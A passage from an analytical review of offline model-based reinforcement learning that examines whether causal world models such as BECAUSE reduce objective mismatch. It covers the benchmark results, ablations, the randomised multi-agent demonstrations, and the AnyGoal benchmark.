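These calculations require the hidden variable to be memoryless, meaning it depends on the past only through the current recorded state. The corridor's wind is memoryless if the environment draws it anew for each trip. A patient's socioeconomic status usually isn't, because it persists and medical records capture it poorly. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, hidden confounders are memoryless exactly when the recorded states and actions have the Markov property. An analyst can test for this property on the log to learn whether this kind of bound is suitable, but the test doesn't show how large Λ should be. If the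 confounder persists, the bias can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and the paper recommends recording more variables or using a model with hidden states.

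## Do causal representations improve results, and is causality the reason?

BECAUSE had the highest average success rate of the eleven methods that Lin and colleagues compared, and its causal mask contributed to this. But their tasks did not test hidden confounding, so the result does not show that BECAUSE removes it. A 2026 analysis of 1,240 world models found that accuracy under new policies depended on how varied the logged actions were, and hardly at all on how accurate the causal graph was.

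### BECAUSE's 18 tasks

Lin and colleagues used three simulated environments: Lift (a robot arm and a cube), Unlock (a key and a door) and Crash, where the planner controls both the cars and the pedestrians and tries to cause a collision. Each environment had three logs, from random, medium and expert behaviour policies. They tested every method in both the original environment and a changed version, for 18 tasks in total. The changed versions had new combinations of cube colour and position, more doors in new places, or a different number of pedestrians.

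MOPO, which has a penalty for uncertainty but no causal structure, had the best average of the ten competitors. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the three logs:

| Environment | MOPO, familiar | BECAUSE, familiar | MOPO, changed | BECAUSE, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 48.8 | 62.0 | 38.2 | 49.1 |
| Unlock | 65.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 59.5 |
| Crash | 46.3 | 81.7 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
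| All | 53.4 | 73.3 | 28.1 | 43.0 |

BECAUSE's advantage over MOPO was statistically significant on 17 of the 18 tasks. BECAUSE also often did much better than the policy that produced its data. In Unlock, the medium policy succeeded 46% of the time, and BECAUSE reached 98% in the familiar environment after learning from that policy's data. In Lift, BECAUSE outperformed only the random policy.

The other causal methods did worse than MOPO on average. CDL scored 44.7% in familiar environments and 24.9% in changed ones, IFactor 44.1% and 27.2%, and Denoised MDP 40.5% and 23.5%. These methods were designed for online learning, and Lin and colleagues used only the methods' model-training objectives, so the comparison may understate how well they can perform. It also did not include FOCUS, the offline method most similar to BECAUSE.

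### Does the advantage grow when the environment changes?

If the causal representation mainly protected against changes in the environment, BECAUSE's lead over MOPO should be larger in changed environments than in familiar ones. The lead was 19.9 percentage points in familiar environments and 14.9 in changed ones, although BECAUSE's success rate rose slightly relative to MOPO's, from 1.4 to 1.5 times as high. The pattern also varied widely by task. The lead grew from 11 to 27 points in Unlock, shrank slightly in Lift, and fell from 35 to 6 in Crash.

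In Crash, every method did badly once the number of pedestrians changed. With expert data, BECAUSE's success rate fell from 95.3% to 20.7%. Denoised MDP also scored 20.7%, and CDL scored 18.8%. With medium data, BECAUSE and Denoised MDP both scored 20.3%, slightly below the 22.2% scored by Pace and colleagues' method, which penalizes delphic uncertainty.

According to the paper's text, BECAUSE performed best on eight of the nine tasks in both the familiar and the changed environments. The detailed results support this for the familiar environments, but in the changed ones BECAUSE was best on six tasks, tied on one and behind on two. The larger loss was on Lift with medium data, where BECAUSE scored 32.3% and ICIL, an imitation-learning method, scored 46.8%.

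All of these scores probably overestimate what an offline learner could achieve. Lin and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds, took the best performance from each run and averaged the ten results. Picking the best of several noisy tests inflates a score. If a policy succeeds half the time and we test it ten times on 20 episodes each, its best test will show a success rate of about 67% on average. An offline learner also can't choose its best version this way. Lin and colleagues scored every method the same way, so the ranking may still be right, but methods whose performance varies more benefit more.

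### What the mask and the pessimism contribute

The researchers also removed parts of BECAUSE to measure how much each one helped:

| Version | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete BECAUSE | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| Optimistic instead of pessimistic planning | 64.4% | 32.4% |
| No sparse mask | 57.9% | 33.2% |
| Mask estimated once, without repeated updates | 39.3% | 25.2% |

The causal mask added 15.4 points in familiar environments and 9.8 in changed ones, while pessimism, the usual remedy for poor coverage, added 8.9 and 10.6. In changed environments, pessimism therefore helped about as much as the mask. Even without the mask, BECAUSE scored about five points higher than MOPO, so other differences between the two methods also matter.

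The mask's causal benefit should be clearest in Lift, because the training data contain a misleading correlation between colour and position. The mask helped there, but by less after the correlation changed (19 points) than while it held (23 points). It could still have had a causal benefit while the correlation held, because the planner's actions can break other correlations in the training data. But a mask also leaves the model with fewer inputs, which can reduce errors from limited data even if the removed inputs were not spurious. The experiments did not include a random mask with the same number of links, which would help to separate these explanations.

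In the changed Crash tasks, the mask sometimes seemed to lower the score. With expert data, the complete method scored 20.7% and the version without the mask scored 26.9%, although the second figure is uncertain by about six points.

A mask estimated only once was much worse than no mask. In Unlock with medium data, it reduced success in the familiar environment from 98% to 30%. BECAUSE learns its features and mask together, so a mask that fits the features at one point in training may not fit them later. This version also drops the averaging over batches, which could have contributed to the poor result. No version removed only the reweighting formula that Lin and colleagues introduced to deal with the behaviour policy's confounding, so the experiments don't show whether the formula helps.

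### Learning from images

In a smaller experiment, the methods learned Unlock from images instead of a list of variables. BECAUSE again did best:

| Data and environment | ICIL | IFactor | BECAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, familiar | 0.8% | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Random, changed | 1.5% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Medium, familiar | 5.3% | 30.2% | 62.0% |
| Medium, changed | 8.6% | 15.4% | 71.6% |
| Expert, familiar | 8.7% | 34.0% | 63.7% |
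| Expert, changed | 17.1% | 16.7% | 73.6% |

The differences are large with medium and expert data. But the comparison includes neither MOPO, the strongest competitor on the ordinary tasks, nor a version of BECAUSE without the mask. Oddly, BECAUSE also scored about ten points higher in the changed environment, where the agent has more doors to open, than in the familiar one. With expert data, the uncertainty in the higher score is almost 20 points, so chance could explain the difference in that case.

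### A direct test for objective mismatch

Lin and colleagues also tested for objective mismatch directly, because a method can have a high success rate without reducing mismatch. They collected 5,000 episodes of Unlock for each method and measured the model's prediction loss on each episode. If loss is a useful guide to control, it should be lower in successful episodes than in failed ones.

They compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be lower than in the other. They also computed the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the two distributions of loss are:

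| Data | MOPO, p-value | MOPO, distance (×10⁻⁴) | BECAUSE, p-value | BECAUSE, distance (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.000065 | 0.7 | about 0 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 1.1 | about 0 | 3.0 |
| Random | 1.0 | not available | 0.9 | below 0.1 |

The paper states its null hypothesis backwards. It gives the null as "successful episodes have lower loss", which would make a small p-value evidence against the property the researchers want, but they read small p-values as evidence for it. The null hypothesis they tested was presumably that successful episodes do not have lower loss.

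On that reading, BECAUSE's loss was lower in successful episodes than in failed ones with expert and medium data. With random data, there was no sign of this for either method. MOPO's p-value of 1.0 with medium data means its successful episodes tended to have *higher* loss than its failures, which is a clear case of mismatch. MOPO still succeeded in 84.8% of episodes on the familiar version of that task, so a model can fail this test and still support a fairly good policy.

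The test also differs from the original question about objective mismatch, because Lambert and colleagues compared many models to see whether those with better predictions earned more reward, while Lin and colleagues compared episodes from a single model. An agent that fails may simply have wandered into unfamiliar states, where any model predicts worse. The distances are hard to compare across methods because they depend on the scale of each model's loss. Without the same test on BECAUSE with its mask removed, we can't attribute the improvement to causal structure.

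### What the tasks leave out

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim note in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that hidden confounding can arise when the demonstrator and the learner have different sensors. Lin and colleagues describe no such difference in their tasks. Even deleting the cube's colour from the Lift log would not create a hidden confounder of the cube's motion, because colour does not affect how the cube moves.

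The researchers also multiplied the number of what they call confounders by up to eight, and BECAUSE's lead over MOPO grew. This is evidence that BECAUSE is robust to more complicated environments, but it tests hidden confounding only if the added variables influence both the logged actions and their results.

The method by Pace and colleagues, which was designed for hidden confounding, averaged 44.7% in familiar environments and 27.5% in changed ones, no better than MOPO. This suggests that hidden confounding is not the main difficulty in these tasks, but the evidence is weak because the comparison used a weight of at most 0.0001 for the method's uncertainty penalty.

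The paper appeared in July 2024, and Lin and colleagues revised it in March 2025. No one appears to have independently replicated its experiments yet. The two 2026 studies discussed below test related ideas, but neither includes BECAUSE.

### Demonstrations with random actions

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* examines data from several agents whose intentions are not in the log. The researchers made the demonstrators act at random part of the time. For each agent i, the probability of an action became:

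$$P^{\sigma}(a^i|s) = (1-\sigma)\,\pi^i_{\text{exp}}(a^i|s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a^i)$$

Here $\pi^i_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert policy, ζ is a random choice of action and σ is the strength of the randomisation. With σ = 0.25, each agent acts at random a quarter of the time.

To find the effect of one agent's action, the method averages over what the other agents usually do:

$$P(s'|do(a^i),H) = \sum_{a^{-i}} P(s'|a^i,a^{-i},H)\,P(a^{-i}|H)$$

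H is the recorded history, and $a^{-i}$ the actions of the other agents. For example, suppose a heavy door opens only when two robots push it together. An unrecorded signal comes half the time. Both robots push when it comes, and neither pushes otherwise. In the log, every push by the first robot opens the door. If we made that robot push regardless of the signal, the door would open only half the time.

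The formula gives the correct answer, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%, but it requires examples of the first robot pushing alone, and the log has none. Randomisation can supply them. If each robot instead acts at random 20% of the time, choosing to push in half of those cases, the first robot pushes alone in 9% of all moments, and the log shows that the door then stays shut. The randomisation does not remove the association between the robots, because the first robot's pushes still open the door 82% of the time in this log.

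This works because intentions are assumed to affect the next state only through the recorded actions. In one of the paper's examples, a driver may intend to run a yellow light, but the intention affects the car only through the throttle. So once the log includes everyone's actions, the intention is no longer a hidden confounder in the sense used here.

The windy corridor violates this assumption because the wind affects both the demonstrator's choice and the result. If the demonstrator chose at random on half the trips, the short route would still succeed on 70% of its logged trips, although its true success rate is 50%. A learner could get the correct rate by using only the random trips, but only if the data identified them. Someone would also have to add the randomness while collecting the data. The researchers advise against uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate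 safety layer.

### A bound that depends on coverage

The study proves a bound on the error in any policy's value. With N logged transitions, n agents and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, it is:

$$\big|\hat{V}^{\pi}-V^{\pi}\big| \le \left(\varepsilon + J\,(N\sigma^n)^{-1/2}\right)\cdot\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

J depends on the size of the problem, and ε is the error that remains because the network cannot fit the data perfectly. The factor outside the brackets comes from the simulation lemma. The term $\sigma^n$ comes from the chance that all n agents act at random at once. These random actions guarantee that every combination of actions sometimes appears. With σ = 0.1, two agents need 100 times as much data as they would with fully random actions, and four agents need 10,000 times as much.

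The bound is therefore about coverage. It has no term for a confounder that affects outcomes directly, because the assumption about intentions rules one out. It is also very loose. Reducing the statistical part of the one-step error to 0.1 would require about 800 million transitions with 100 states, two agents with five actions each, σ = 0.5, a failure probability of 0.05 and a least common state that makes up 0.1% of the log. The researchers treat the bound as qualitative guidance.

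In the formula, more randomness is always better if the frequency of the rarest state stays fixed, but randomness can change that frequency. In Giveway, two agents must pass each other in a narrow corridor with one small recess. When they acted almost entirely at random, they reached only 13% of the states where they had to coordinate. Models tested on near-optimal behaviour there did best when trained with σ between 0.25 and 0.5.

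### Randomisation or a better graph?

The researchers compared 1,240 trained models to see whether more accurate causal graphs led to better predictions. The models covered three environments, six architectures and a range of σ values. Five of the architectures received a graph estimated from data, and one, called AWM, did not.

Within comparable groups of runs, graph error correlated with prediction error under an adversarial policy at +0.59, which looks like evidence that accurate graphs help. Combining all the runs misleadingly linked worse graphs to better predictions, because the environments differ greatly in size and typical error.

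But the correlation was +0.69 for AWM, which never received a graph, so its prediction error can't depend on the graph's accuracy. The strength of randomisation, σ, was in effect a confounder. More randomisation improved both the estimated graphs and the predictions, and with σ held fixed the correlation fell to −0.01.

On average, the models with masks were not significantly better than AWM. This conflicts with another appendix of the same paper, which reports that errors in two environments at the highest σ were about a tenth as large with the mask as without it. The larger analysis is more convincing because it compares models trained on matching data. The version of FOCUS in the study provides little evidence on this question, since it learned only from demonstrations with almost no randomisation.

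The mask did help in some situations. In a stretched version of a two-door room, it cut the median error to 0.53 times AWM's when the agents had a partial view, but it made predictions worse when they had a full view. The mask helped most when the researchers swapped the states of the two doors. No model predicted the doors well, but the mask kept the unfamiliar door states from spoiling predictions about the agents, making the error for the agents about 150 times lower than without it. The mask made no difference when the researchers instead changed the rules of movement so that agents leaving one side of the room reappeared on the other.

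These experiments mostly measured prediction error, not policy success. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where agents planned by simulating future moves. When the researchers changed which player went first, looking further ahead improved decisions made with the masked model but not those made with the unmasked model. When they changed the physics so that marks fell to the bottom of the board, every model failed.

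The tic-tac-toe experiments also included a control that BECAUSE's experiments lack, in which masks had the right number of links but in random places. These masks gave worse predictions than the true mask with every random seed, and with a million games their error was at least 10,000 times as large. Correct links can therefore matter a great deal in some networks. But another architecture applied the mask only to its internal variables, and its error was the same with every mask.

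The study concludes that intervention matters more than coverage, but it uses "coverage" to mean only which game boards appear in the data. In one comparison, two logs contained the same boards, but only one included moves that the expert would not have made. The log with those moves always gave better predictions. This report counts actions as well as states as part of coverage, so the result is evidence that better coverage improves predictions.

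### Failures that need no confounder

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) supports the same explanation. This benchmark trains world models on expert demonstrations, then tests them on new goals that require unfamiliar combinations of familiar states and actions. In the training task Push-T, for example, an expert far from a block almost always moves towards it, so a model can fit the demonstrations by predicting movement towards the block whatever action it receives. It then fails at Avoid-T, where the agent has to steer around the block.

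The researchers tested whether models had learned to ignore actions by keeping the state fixed and changing only the action. Predictions changed less in states where the experts nearly always took the same action. The log contains too few other actions in those states, which can explain the result without a hidden variable, even though it looks like a confounding error.

Some models that received the true positions of everything in the scene still planned worse on new tasks involving contact between objects, so recognizing objects in images was not the only difficulty. Their prediction errors on these tasks were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on the original tasks.

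Nam and colleagues also explain how sparse causal structure could help. If each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, the log only has to cover combinations of those inputs, not of all variables. A model of the car's speed that leaves out the wipers can predict braking on a dry day even if most of its examples come from rainy days. This could explain some of the mask's benefit in BECAUSE even without hidden confounding. The learner still has to find the correct links, which can be hard when the data are narrow.

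### Are confounders the "primary source" of objective mismatch?

In the conference abstract, Lin and colleagues say that confounders in the offline data are the "primary source" of objective mismatch. To support this, an experiment would need to vary the strength of confounding while keeping coverage the same, and compare its effect with those of other causes. None of their experiments does this. The 18 tasks show that the whole method works well, and the mismatch test shows a difference between two methods, but neither measures how much of the mismatch comes from confounders.

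Objective mismatch does not always come from hidden confounders. In the 2020 paper that named objective mismatch, the learning agent chose its actions from the recorded state, so no hidden variable influenced both its actions and their results. Control still got worse late in training while the prediction loss improved. In *AnyGoal*, models predicted better on a variant of a simple navigation task than on the original, but the models that learned from images planned worse on the variant. Models that received the agent's true position did not plan worse, which suggests that the problem was in how the image-based models represented the images.

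The claim is more plausible if "confounder" includes every source of spurious correlation. Lin and colleagues use the broader term "spurious correlations" on their conference poster, and say that imperfect behaviour policies and uncertainty in the environment can both be modelled this way. Their experiments fit that description much better. But spurious correlations do not explain every case of objective mismatch. It can also arise because the planner measures the distance to its goal badly, or because a small network uses its capacity on details that don't affect the task.
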